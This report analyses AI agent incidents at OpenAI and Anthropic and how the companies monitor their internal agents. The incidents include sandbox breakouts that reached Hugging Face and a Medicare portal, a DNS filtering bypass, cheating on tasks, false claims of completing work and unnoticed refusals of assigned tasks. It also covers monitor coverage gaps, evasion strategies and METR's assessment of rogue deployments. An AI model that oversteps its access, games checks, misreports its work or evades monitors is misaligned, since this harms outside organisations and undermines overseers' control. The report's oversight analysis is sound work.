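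OpenAI and Anthropic gave different explanations. OpenAI's agents broke through restrictions to reach Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was online. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated is less worrying than one that knows it is breaking the rules, but Claude's mistaken belief made little difference to the company whose website Claude Opus 4.7 attacked in four separate runs.

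Anthropic took longer to find its earliest incidents than OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach, but it published much sooner after finding them. The earliest incidents dated from April, at least 84 days before the review began. Anthropic published its findings seven days after the review began. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach after 54 days, and the public learned of it 43 days later.

The size of each search is a poor measure of how much misconduct it would catch. A monitor that looks for break-outs and unexpected internet access could miss an agent that misuses access it was supposed to have. For example, OpenAI had allowed the agents on DseWiki to read the web, and the Medicare agent's task was to do research online. An outside evaluator could test a company's search by planting transcripts of known misconduct among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitors found. Without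 such a test, outsiders can't tell from a report of four cases in 481 million transcripts how many others the search missed.

The companies' statements about affected parties are also hard to check. OpenAI says it notified the Australian organisations and gave them technical information. But DseWiki's host told reporters he had heard nothing. A public list of affected services would let owners check whether theirs were affected, although some might not want to be listed.

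### When delay is justified

A developer that finds a suspicious transcript may not know at first whether the agent entered another system. The agent might have failed, misread the result or been working in a simulation. A company reviewing billions of runs could send many false alarms if it reported every suspicion, and recipients would need time to check each one. Services Australia needed several days to confirm the flaw even with OpenAI's description of it.

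Security is another reason to wait before publishing. If OpenAI had announced the flaw in the Medicare portal before the agency fixed it, other attackers could have exploited it. The victim may also want time to prepare. In the released messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the Australian government was ready.

These are good reasons to delay publication, but most of them don't justify not telling the victim. For at least 29 days after OpenAI documented the breach, Services Australia was running a portal with a serious flaw it didn't know about. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if 10 hours is much too low, a month is a long time to leave a flaw open. OpenAI could have sent a short, confidential warning in August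 and the confirmed details later.

An early warning can also speed up the investigation. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on July 20, before it understood what its agents had done, and Hugging Face's reply gave OpenAI the connection it was missing. The best argument against warning on first suspicion is the number of false alarms. A company could limit these by first checking that the transcript contains a real outside address and a successful response, which should take less than a month.

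### Who decides what counts as an incident

OpenAI's July 28 update distinguishes among breaching an entire platform, using individual accounts, and using public services without any breach. This scale is reasonable for a security team, but it can leave out what matters to the people affected. For example, OpenAI didn't treat the DseWiki posts as a security incident, even though repairs took weeks. Even the Australian government described the Medicare breach as both relatively minor and unacceptable.

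A developer has to make the first judgement, because only it has the transcripts. Strict penalties for every incident a company discovers could also discourage it from searching its old transcripts, since it would have fewer incidents to report if it didn't look. Nobody else had found the Medicare breach before OpenAI's review did.

But disclosure brings the developer bad publicity and possibly legal trouble, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high. An outside rule could require the developer to notify the owner whenever an agent enters a system without permission, whatever the harm or the agent's reasons. That would cover Medicare, Hugging Face and Anthropic's four cases if the models got into outside systems. It might not cover DseWiki, where anyone could edit, so the rule would also need to cover agents that persist after an owner removes their work or blocks them.

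The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach, including a new AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting of breaches within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly would receive some protection from penalties. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure is currently up to the companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents. Police have not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody formally reported a crime.

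The government hasn't said how long companies will have to report (a later section covers the deadlines in existing laws). When that period starts could matter as much as its length. If it started only once a company had confirmed every detail, OpenAI could have spent the same month checking the facts and still reported on time. If it started when the company had good reason to believe that an agent had entered somebody else's system, the warning to Services Australia would probably have been due in August.

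## What OpenAI and Anthropic see of their own internal agents

OpenAI had stored transcripts of both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, but it took nine days to connect its agents with the first and up to 54 days to find the second. Reviewing transcripts is harder than storing them. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026, too many for its employees to follow. Both companies therefore use automated monitors to flag transcripts for people to review.

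### From a transcript to a decision

Suppose an internal agent has to compare two training runs, but the scores are in a folder it has no permission to open. It searches the company's code for an employee's password and tries to use it.

Anthropic's first check on its internal agents is an "online" monitor that screens every action on the company's most-used internal platform before the agent takes it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The screening usually takes seconds, and the monitor can block the action. In August it analysed more than 1 billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. But a block usually stops only a single action. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report, that agents can and do keep looking for another way.

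An "offline" monitor reads the stored transcript after the run, so it can catch misconduct that looks innocent one step at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from outside systems, so that it could upload code to GitHub, a code-hosting site. Earlier models had given up on the upload. Many steps in such an attempt could look like ordinary debugging, so a monitor has to read the whole run to recognize what the model is doing.

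OpenAI described its monitoring system in a March 2026 post, *How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor reads the full conversation within about 30 minutes of its end, and concerning cases go to staff. OpenAI expects staff either to dismiss a false alarm quickly or to pause the agent's activity within 30 minutes.

Anthropic's offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter out likely false alarms and summarise the rest, and people review about 50 high-priority cases a week. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), these reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to limit the harm a model could do if it worked against its developer. In the example, one of them might see the attempted password theft, judge whether it was real, and have the run stopped.

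### Which agents the monitors cover

Anthropic's claim to screen every action applies only to its most-used internal platform. Its other monitoring has expanded since its February 2026 Risk Report, which listed offline monitoring of Claude Code, monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and security monitoring. On August 31, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents and added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments. Some of those environments remained paused until staff could review them or install an updated version.

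According to rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its monitoring didn't cover all agent use and that there were simple ways to disable it. Only about half of the text that passed through its agent software reached one of the main monitors at some point. This doesn't contradict the claim about screening every action, because the two figures describe different monitors and different sets of agents. But somebody who read only the "100 percent" figure could easily overestimate how much Anthropic sees.

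OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models across "most" deployment settings, and the March figures concern coding agents in particular. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an OpenAI incident report, updated in October, about agents that launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

How much these gaps matter depends on which agents go unmonitored. A monitor that missed 5 percent of runs at random would still have a good chance of catching an agent that misbehaved repeatedly. The same gap would be much more dangerous if it included the agents with the most access, or if an agent could move its work there. Readers can't tell which case applies from a statement that "most" runs are monitored.

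### How few transcripts people read

Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues inferred it from two figures the company does publish, 100,000 flags a week and a rate of one to two flags per thousand transcripts. The rate also appears in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Together, the figures imply 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, so the 50 that people review are between one in 1 million and one in 2 million of the total.

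| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: transcripts flagged per week | About 100,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: flags per thousand transcripts | One to two | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: transcripts that people review per week | About 50 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: all transcripts per week | 50 to 100 million | Inference by Pistillo and colleagues |
| Anthropic: share of transcripts that people review | 0.00005 to 0.0001 percent | Inference by Pistillo and colleagues |
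| OpenAI: share of internal coding runs sent for review | 0.001 to 0.01 percent | Inference by Pistillo and colleagues from OpenAI's March post |

This estimate depends on what Anthropic counts as a transcript. If 30,000 agents working around the clock produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each agent must finish one every three to six minutes. Each transcript would also contain only about two to five of the decisions that the online monitor checked in August. Many transcripts may therefore be pieces of longer jobs, in which case people look into a larger share of jobs than of transcripts. Or the published figures may cover different groups of agents, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

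OpenAI's share appears to be at least 10 times higher than Anthropic's, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI is more careful. OpenAI's figure covers coding agents from several months earlier, and a coding run may be much longer than one of Anthropic's transcripts.

### Why a small share can still catch most misconduct

The share of transcripts that people read is a poor measure of how much misconduct they catch. Suppose that 40 out of 100 million transcripts contain serious misconduct. If the monitor flags all 40 and later filtering keeps them among the top 50, which people then read, reviewers will see every case while reading 0.00005 percent of the total. If they read a million transcripts chosen at random, they would probably find none.

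The main danger is misconduct that the monitor misses. Extra reviewers wouldn't catch it, because they see only what the monitor flags. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, and at Anthropic the agents and the monitor are both Claude models.

Anthropic has already missed serious cases. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account of Claude's break-ins at real organisations suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught them. The review that found those break-ins missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

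Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts. A simple scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent) that the scan flagged. The search found no further incidents. The four known incidents happened in tests, which Anthropic's routine monitors may not have covered at the time. They are therefore better evidence that the monitoring had gaps in coverage than that the monitors missed problems in transcripts they checked.

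The companies could measure detection much better by planting known misconduct. Pistillo and colleagues propose counting the planted flaws that get past both monitors and human reviewers. Apollo Research has tested monitoring tools from both companies with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of human review or of the AI summaries that precede it. OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. So even if a monitor flagged the attempted password theft, a summary could leave out the password and the reviewer could dismiss the case.

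### How long it takes to stop a run

OpenAI has published unusually precise response times for one incident. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training was supposed to do research using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that.

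So almost nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had started looking. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped. An instant flag would have saved at most 15 minutes, while a working automatic stop could have saved more than two hours. OpenAI had a similar problem in June, when on-call staff received an alarm about the ExploitGym agents and advised that the run could continue.

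The delay probably did little harm this time. After a test question worked, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more, and 14 of them contained clues from its research task. The other four are more worrying because they asked for ways to reach more of the web. In its safety case, the argument that the training was safe enough to run, OpenAI had assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access, and says it won't resume training that model.

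Anthropic's human reviews can take much longer. The company says they almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days during early deployments. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Claude agents once refused parts of an assigned task without the people running them noticing, and a manual review found the problem three days later. A review after several days can still reveal a pattern of sabotage or a badly designed test. But it is too late to stop an agent that does its damage within hours, so Anthropic depends on the online monitor or whoever is running the agent to stop one.

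Pistillo and colleagues worry about what would happen if many agents misbehaved at once. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, or almost two years. They acknowledge that staff could work faster in an emergency, but think this might not be enough. At 10 times the usual pace, clearing the backlog would still take 10 weeks.

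The example makes most sense if a person must review all 5,000 cases. Anthropic's monitor produces 100,000 flags in a normal week, and automated filtering reduces them to about 50, so 5,000 ordinary flags would add only 5 percent to the load. In a real incident, the filter might not dismiss the flags, because they would be genuine. But many would probably come from agents doing the same thing. Staff could read a few transcripts, stop the group and study the rest later, as long as they could identify the group and somebody had the authority to stop it. The DNS incident suggests that authority could be a bigger problem than reading speed, since OpenAI needed 2.5 hours to stop a single run.

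### Why monitors need the chain of thought

A monitor that sees only an agent's actions often has to guess their purpose. An agent might use the same command to delete a log file whether it is making room on a full disk or removing evidence. The agent's chain of thought can reveal the purpose, sometimes before the agent acts. A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company and found gaps, but METR (2026) judged that monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher's attempts almost immediately.

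This advantage lasts only while models write down their real reasons, and training that penalises suspicious reasoning can teach them to leave that reasoning out. Anthropic says it designed the classifier for its training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the classifier.

A developer can also create this pressure by accident. Webull reports that chains of thought leaked into Anthropic's reward calculations in an estimated 2.7 percent of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the figure a lower bound and aims to get it below 0.1 percent. The leak gives monitors less reason to trust the models' written reasoning, though it doesn't prove that either model learned to disguise it. The faked transcripts from the Hugging Face attack showed that records of an agent's actions can be unreliable too.

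OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be harder to monitor than earlier models. In his letter of September 9, Senator Blumenthal cited reports that changes made by OpenAI had left Astra "even less auditable and more prone to deception". His letter only summarizes those reports and doesn't establish how much more misconduct OpenAI's monitors would miss. In August, OpenAI had said it was investing significantly more computing power in monitoring chains of thought, partly because of Astra's capabilities, so that it could intervene faster. With more computing power, OpenAI can check more of Astra's written reasoning sooner, but it would still miss any reasons that Astra doesn't write down.

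OpenAI could measure the decline by giving a monitor known cases of misconduct by Astra and by an older model, once with the chains of thought and once without. If the chains of thought improved detection much less for Astra, OpenAI would need to rely more on restricting what Astra can access.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. Scripps News notes that there is no industry-wide standard for reporting such incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing alarming problems it didn't have to disclose, but his favourable view assumes that the company isn't leaving out the worst of them.

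Outsiders can at least compare the published numbers and follow them over time. Anthropic has promised to publish its figures regularly. If flags doubled while human reviews stayed at 50 a week, outsiders would know the company was leaving more of the judgement to AI.

OpenAI's regular reports on misbehaviour are less useful for this purpose. The first six cases, from the previous six months, included models that concealed mistakes, made up a citation and uploaded files to the public internet. They are good evidence that such things happen, but they can't show how often, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and didn't give the total number of runs.

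Anthropic devoted between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety work of all kinds in one sample week, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Scripps News describes this as the share for "safety monitoring", but the figures don't show how much of its computing resources Anthropic uses to watch its agents.

Outsiders can't check the most important facts, which are whether staff were right to dismiss a flag, how much agent activity goes unmonitored, and how serious the known weaknesses are. Anthropic described specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its August report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is sensible, because a public guide to disabling the monitors could help the agents that the monitors are meant to catch. But the redaction also means that only someone with access to the company's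 systems can judge whether the weaknesses are minor. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which might let them count the unmonitored runs.

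## METR's assessment of internal agents at four companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, study their internal agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026, covers the period from February 16 to March 16. It mainly assesses whether agents inside these companies could have set up other agents that nobody had authorised, and how hard those would have been to stop.

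### Assessing a company instead of a model

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw (unedited) chains of thought. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how its pace of progress was changing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could release, and METR wrote the public report on all four.

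Evaluators more often test a single model shortly before its release, as METR did with GPT-5 in 2025. These tests can measure what a model can do and, less reliably, what it is inclined to do. But whether a model could get away with misconduct depends on the company running it, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out. The same model could be much more dangerous at a company that gives it all of an employee's permissions than at one that confines it.

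METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had proposed the alternative a few months earlier. METR would assess each company "as an entity" at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry.

Periodic assessments have their own weaknesses. METR published its findings nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and a company could have started using a much more capable model the day after it closed. Outsiders also might not notice if a company skipped a periodic assessment, whereas they notice when a model is released without a test because the release is public.

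### What counts as a rogue deployment

METR defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Suppose an agent running an experiment for a researcher runs short of computing power, so it uses the researcher's permissions to start another machine and runs a second agent there. If nobody approved or knows about the second agent, it is a rogue deployment, even if it is only helping with the experiment.

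A rogue deployment can therefore be small and fairly harmless. The danger grows with its size and robustness, meaning how well it could survive the company's security and monitoring. METR organised its evidence by asking whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

### Means

METR drew on six benchmarks, four of them its own, eight open-ended tasks that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the source code.

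The agents were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. David Rein, the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company, compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past them. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling the two kinds apart. With only 32 strategies, this result rules out expertise but not modest skill, because a model guessing at random would still get 19 or more right (about 60 percent) nearly one time in five.

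METR explains that agents do best when they can make many small attempts and get quick feedback on each. An agent trying to stay hidden can't work that way, because a single failed attempt may alert the company. 80,000 Hours describes the same weakness in a more ordinary task. Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four runs.

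### Motive

Most of the evidence on motive comes from cases of cheating. Once METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. In another case, a model that was supposed to make a program run faster disabled the timer instead.

The 80 percent figure is an extreme, and companies report much lower rates on ordinary work. The rate seems to depend heavily on whether the model can do the task honestly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for the previous model.

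One incident is closer to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 had instructions to use GPT-3.5, an older model, through an account that had no credit left. It noted that the scorer would check only its output, searched online for a free model and used that instead. An agent that behaved the same way at an AI developer might take extra computing power to finish its assignment, even if it had no larger goal.

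METR also collected incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated them by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had tried to hide this. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits, sometimes egregiously. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies chose which private incidents to share, so the collection can't show how common such behavior is.

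### Opportunity

Internal agents often have the permissions of the employee who started them, which can include starting new jobs on the company's cloud computers. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality, and a skilled enough agent could have disabled or fooled them.

Rein's three weeks at Anthropic provided the most direct evidence. He concluded that Anthropic couldn't rely on its monitoring to catch any particular action by a badly misaligned Claude. But serious damage would require many actions, and he estimated that the company would catch the model within a few days, or weeks at most. An Anthropic employee had initiated this exercise separately from the four-company assessment. METR had no equivalent test at Google, Meta or OpenAI, so its findings about opportunity there depend much more on what the companies told it.

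METR was more optimistic about monitors that read chains of thought. Information about the models' architecture (how their internal calculations are arranged) showed that the models couldn't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. METR also tested the models on four benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning.

The companies also said they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training might have made the reasoning a less reliable record. Their statement doesn't cover accidents, such as the leak of chains of thought into the reward calculations for Anthropic's later models.

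Some safeguards don't depend on monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours, two people must approve access to model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, so an agent using one employee's permissions couldn't copy the weights without deceiving somebody else. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule.

### What METR concluded

METR concluded that internal agents at the time "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust. An agent could have taken about as much computing power as its user had access to, set up other agents on it, and hidden them from a user who wasn't looking closely. It couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

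This claim is about what agents could have done. 80,000 Hours goes further by saying that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity to pursue "their own independent goals". METR's evidence better fits agents that would overstep to complete the tasks people had given them.

The reassuring part of the conclusion depends on the assumption that someone at the company investigates. That assumption failed at OpenAI in June, when on-call staff let the ExploitGym agents continue. Those agents weren't strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them itself. METR also expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the months after its report.

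### How the terms of access could bias the report

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement over some earlier agreements, which required it to submit reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, told them this was notice and not a request for permission, and made minor edits in response. A company could still withhold facts that supported a conclusion it disliked.

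The right to leave silently could have introduced a much larger bias. A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before that point, so a company could read METR's findings and then leave.

If six companies had joined and the two with the worst monitoring had withdrawn, the public would have read a report on the other four without knowing that any were missing. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. The option to withdraw also gave each participating company leverage over METR, which would lose the company's cooperation if it left.

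METR says that it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. The process was also new, and a company might reasonably have refused to join if it couldn't withdraw. That second reason weakens with each round. METR could remove much of the bias next time by naming the participants at the start, so that outsiders would notice if one left.

Companies could also redact their non-public information or have METR present it without their names. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, so the published report probably contains less evidence for those claims than METR had. If METR reports a serious weakness without naming the company, customers and regulators can't press that company to fix it. METR also tried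 not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so the public has little idea which one manages its agents best.

METR acknowledges that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. A careful editor would cut many such claims anyway, but applying that standard only to criticism would bias the report, and METR doesn't say whether it also cut weakly supported praise. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. METR takes no payment for this work but can't do it without the companies' permission. One commenter on the summary argued that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

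METR stands by its conclusions but says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Since the terms mostly favoured the companies, its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is easier to trust than its finding that robust ones were not. The second finding has some support that didn't depend on what the companies said about themselves, including the agents' poor judgement in METR's own tests.

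Publishing more of the evidence is one way to make such a report more trustworthy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that readers should be able to form their own view of the risk and notice when an evaluator is too friendly to a company. Ajeya Cotra led the four-company report with Hjalmar Wijk but wrote the essay in her own name. She adds that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, so redacting the account of a good monitor can also keep competitors from copying it. She accepts that trade secrets will make complete openness impossible.

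### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but had not published a second four-company report by November 20. On that date, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed two exercises, the pilot and one from August to October. The second exercise's dates match those of METR's study of AI research at Anthropic alone, which the next section covers. METR doesn't appear to have announced whether the four-company repeat has begun or what its terms will be.

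METR's terms for other work have changed since the pilot, though not always in its favour. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review by METR and Redwood Research in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

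| Work | Company's control over publication | What METR could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Could redact non-public information or leave silently; no approval of the public report | Noted them if it judged them highly relevant |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Public summary only; OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Could not disclose them independently |
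| Study of AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Could disclose them and say whether findings depended on them |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, announced October 15 | No veto over findings; narrowly defined redactions | Can question them publicly |

The last of these arrangements followed a dispute over who would control evaluators' reports. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews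 with staff and timely publication.

Anthropic announced its new terms the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

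But these terms exclude model architecture, along with customer data and legally privileged information. The lack of architectural information could be a significant loss, because METR had used it to judge whether models could reason at length without writing their reasoning down. If Anthropic adopted a new design that made this possible, METR might have to learn of it from the models' behaviour or from a company statement.

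The companies have discussed a rule that could also make the four-company exercise harder to repeat. To protect trade secrets, it would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR could send a different team to each company if the rule applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to assess the companies one after another, and its first findings might be months old by the time it finished the last assessment.

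## How much AI research is done by AI: Anthropic's figures and METR's check

Outsiders need to know how much of a developer's AI R&D its internal agents already do, because a developer that automates this work may improve its models faster than regulators can respond. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D. Two months later, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. METR had seen extensive internal data, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

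### How Anthropic graded its research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades research tasks by automation level, from AL0 to AL5. The invented examples below show how the scale applies to a test of a new mix of training data.

| Level | AI's part in the task | How the test might go |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | A researcher writes the script, runs it and interprets the scores unaided |
| AL1 to AL3 | Increasing, but short of leading | The researcher plans the test, and Claude writes the script or drafts the summary |
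| AL4 | Claude leads under human supervision | Claude plans the test, runs it and interprets the scores, and the researcher checks the work |
| AL5 | Full autonomy | Claude does all of this without supervision |

Anthropic had its own models grade a sample of its R&D tasks. Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. A person still supervised that work, so the result doesn't mean Claude did a quarter of Anthropic's research on its own.

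Using Claude as the grader lets Anthropic cover many more tasks than its staff could read, but it makes the result harder to trust. A researcher might work out an idea over lunch, then give Claude a short instruction. The written record would contain mostly Claude's work, so the grader could conclude that Claude had led. Anthropic could test for this by asking researchers to grade a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's grades.

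The percentage also depends on which tasks get done at all. If people lead 100 tasks a month, and Claude makes small experiments so easy that the company adds 35 it would once have skipped, all led by Claude, then Claude leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, although people still lead 100. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, cites a researcher who said that AI had led people to try far more ideas, including some they would once have skipped to save a day or two of coding. The additional experiments may be valuable, but they don't replace work that people were doing.

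A high share of AI-written code is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development and that evidence from inside the companies is needed. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. But Claude can write all the code for a project without leading any of the research, if a researcher decides what to build.

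Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year, according to thezvi. A straight line through the February and August figures gives similar dates, with Claude leading about half the work in February 2027 and three-quarters in August 2027. Agents probably took over the easiest tasks first, so the rest may take longer, but better models could speed up the change. Six months of data is too little to tell which will happen.

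### How an average can hide a fully automated team

An average of 26 percent could mean that Claude leads about a quarter of every team's tasks, or nearly all of one team's tasks and few of the others'. The table shows an imaginary developer with four teams that each do 100 tasks.

| Team | Tasks led by AI if spread evenly | Tasks led by AI if concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 26 | 2 |
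| Model design | 26 | 1 |
| Computing efficiency | 26 | 1 |
| Safety testing | 26 | 100 |
| All 400 tasks | 104 (26 percent) | 104 (26 percent) |

The second developer would be much more worrying because AI would lead all its safety testing. If the AI had a blind spot, the people supervising it would have no tests of their own to compare with its results. Publishing a separate figure for each kind of work would reveal this, but competitors could also learn where AI helps most, so a company might prefer to publish only the average.

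If the average simply counts tasks, it also gives routine and critical ones equal weight. This seems to matter at Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own. That is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the tasks, since people supervise those tasks and many of them may be less important. Anthropic's researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that more autonomous contributions could come soon.

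### OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays

In November 2026, OpenAI reported 5.7 agent workdays for each workday of a human researcher. Anthropic's figure instead measures the share of tasks that Claude leads, so neither figure can be converted into the other.

OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent workdays to each researcher workday measures time worked, so it doesn't mean that agents do 85 percent of the research (5.7 out of 6.7 workdays). If a researcher chose six settings to test and gave one to each of six agents, which worked all day, the ratio would be six, though the researcher led the whole project. At another company, agents might lead a quarter of all tasks but finish each in a few minutes, and the ratio would be far below one. The ratio could also rise because agents were spending more time on approaches that failed.

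OpenAI's figures for how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths are more informative. Naam uses them in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is for real research. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks of about nine minutes. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

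Those estimates depend on a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on a capability index doubles the length of the tasks a model can do. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points, so a small error in the rule wouldn't explain it. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark results don't transfer directly to research, but weaker evidence that AI adds little to research, because an agent that often fails can still save time when its mistakes are easy to spot.

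### What METR examined

METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why. The study took place at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its report on November 5.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training, staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on agents, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but left out especially sensitive ones. METR called the access unprecedented, and Brinsa writes that it exceeded METR's expectations.

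METR still relied largely on Anthropic's own records. It did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic refused a few of its data requests. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration collected much of the data, did some of the analysis and gave METR feedback. METR could compare the benchmark scores with computing and staffing data and employees' statements, but it would have struggled to notice a score that Anthropic had recorded wrongly.

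METR doesn't seem to have set out to find a large acceleration. According to thezvi, its team hadn't expected one, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

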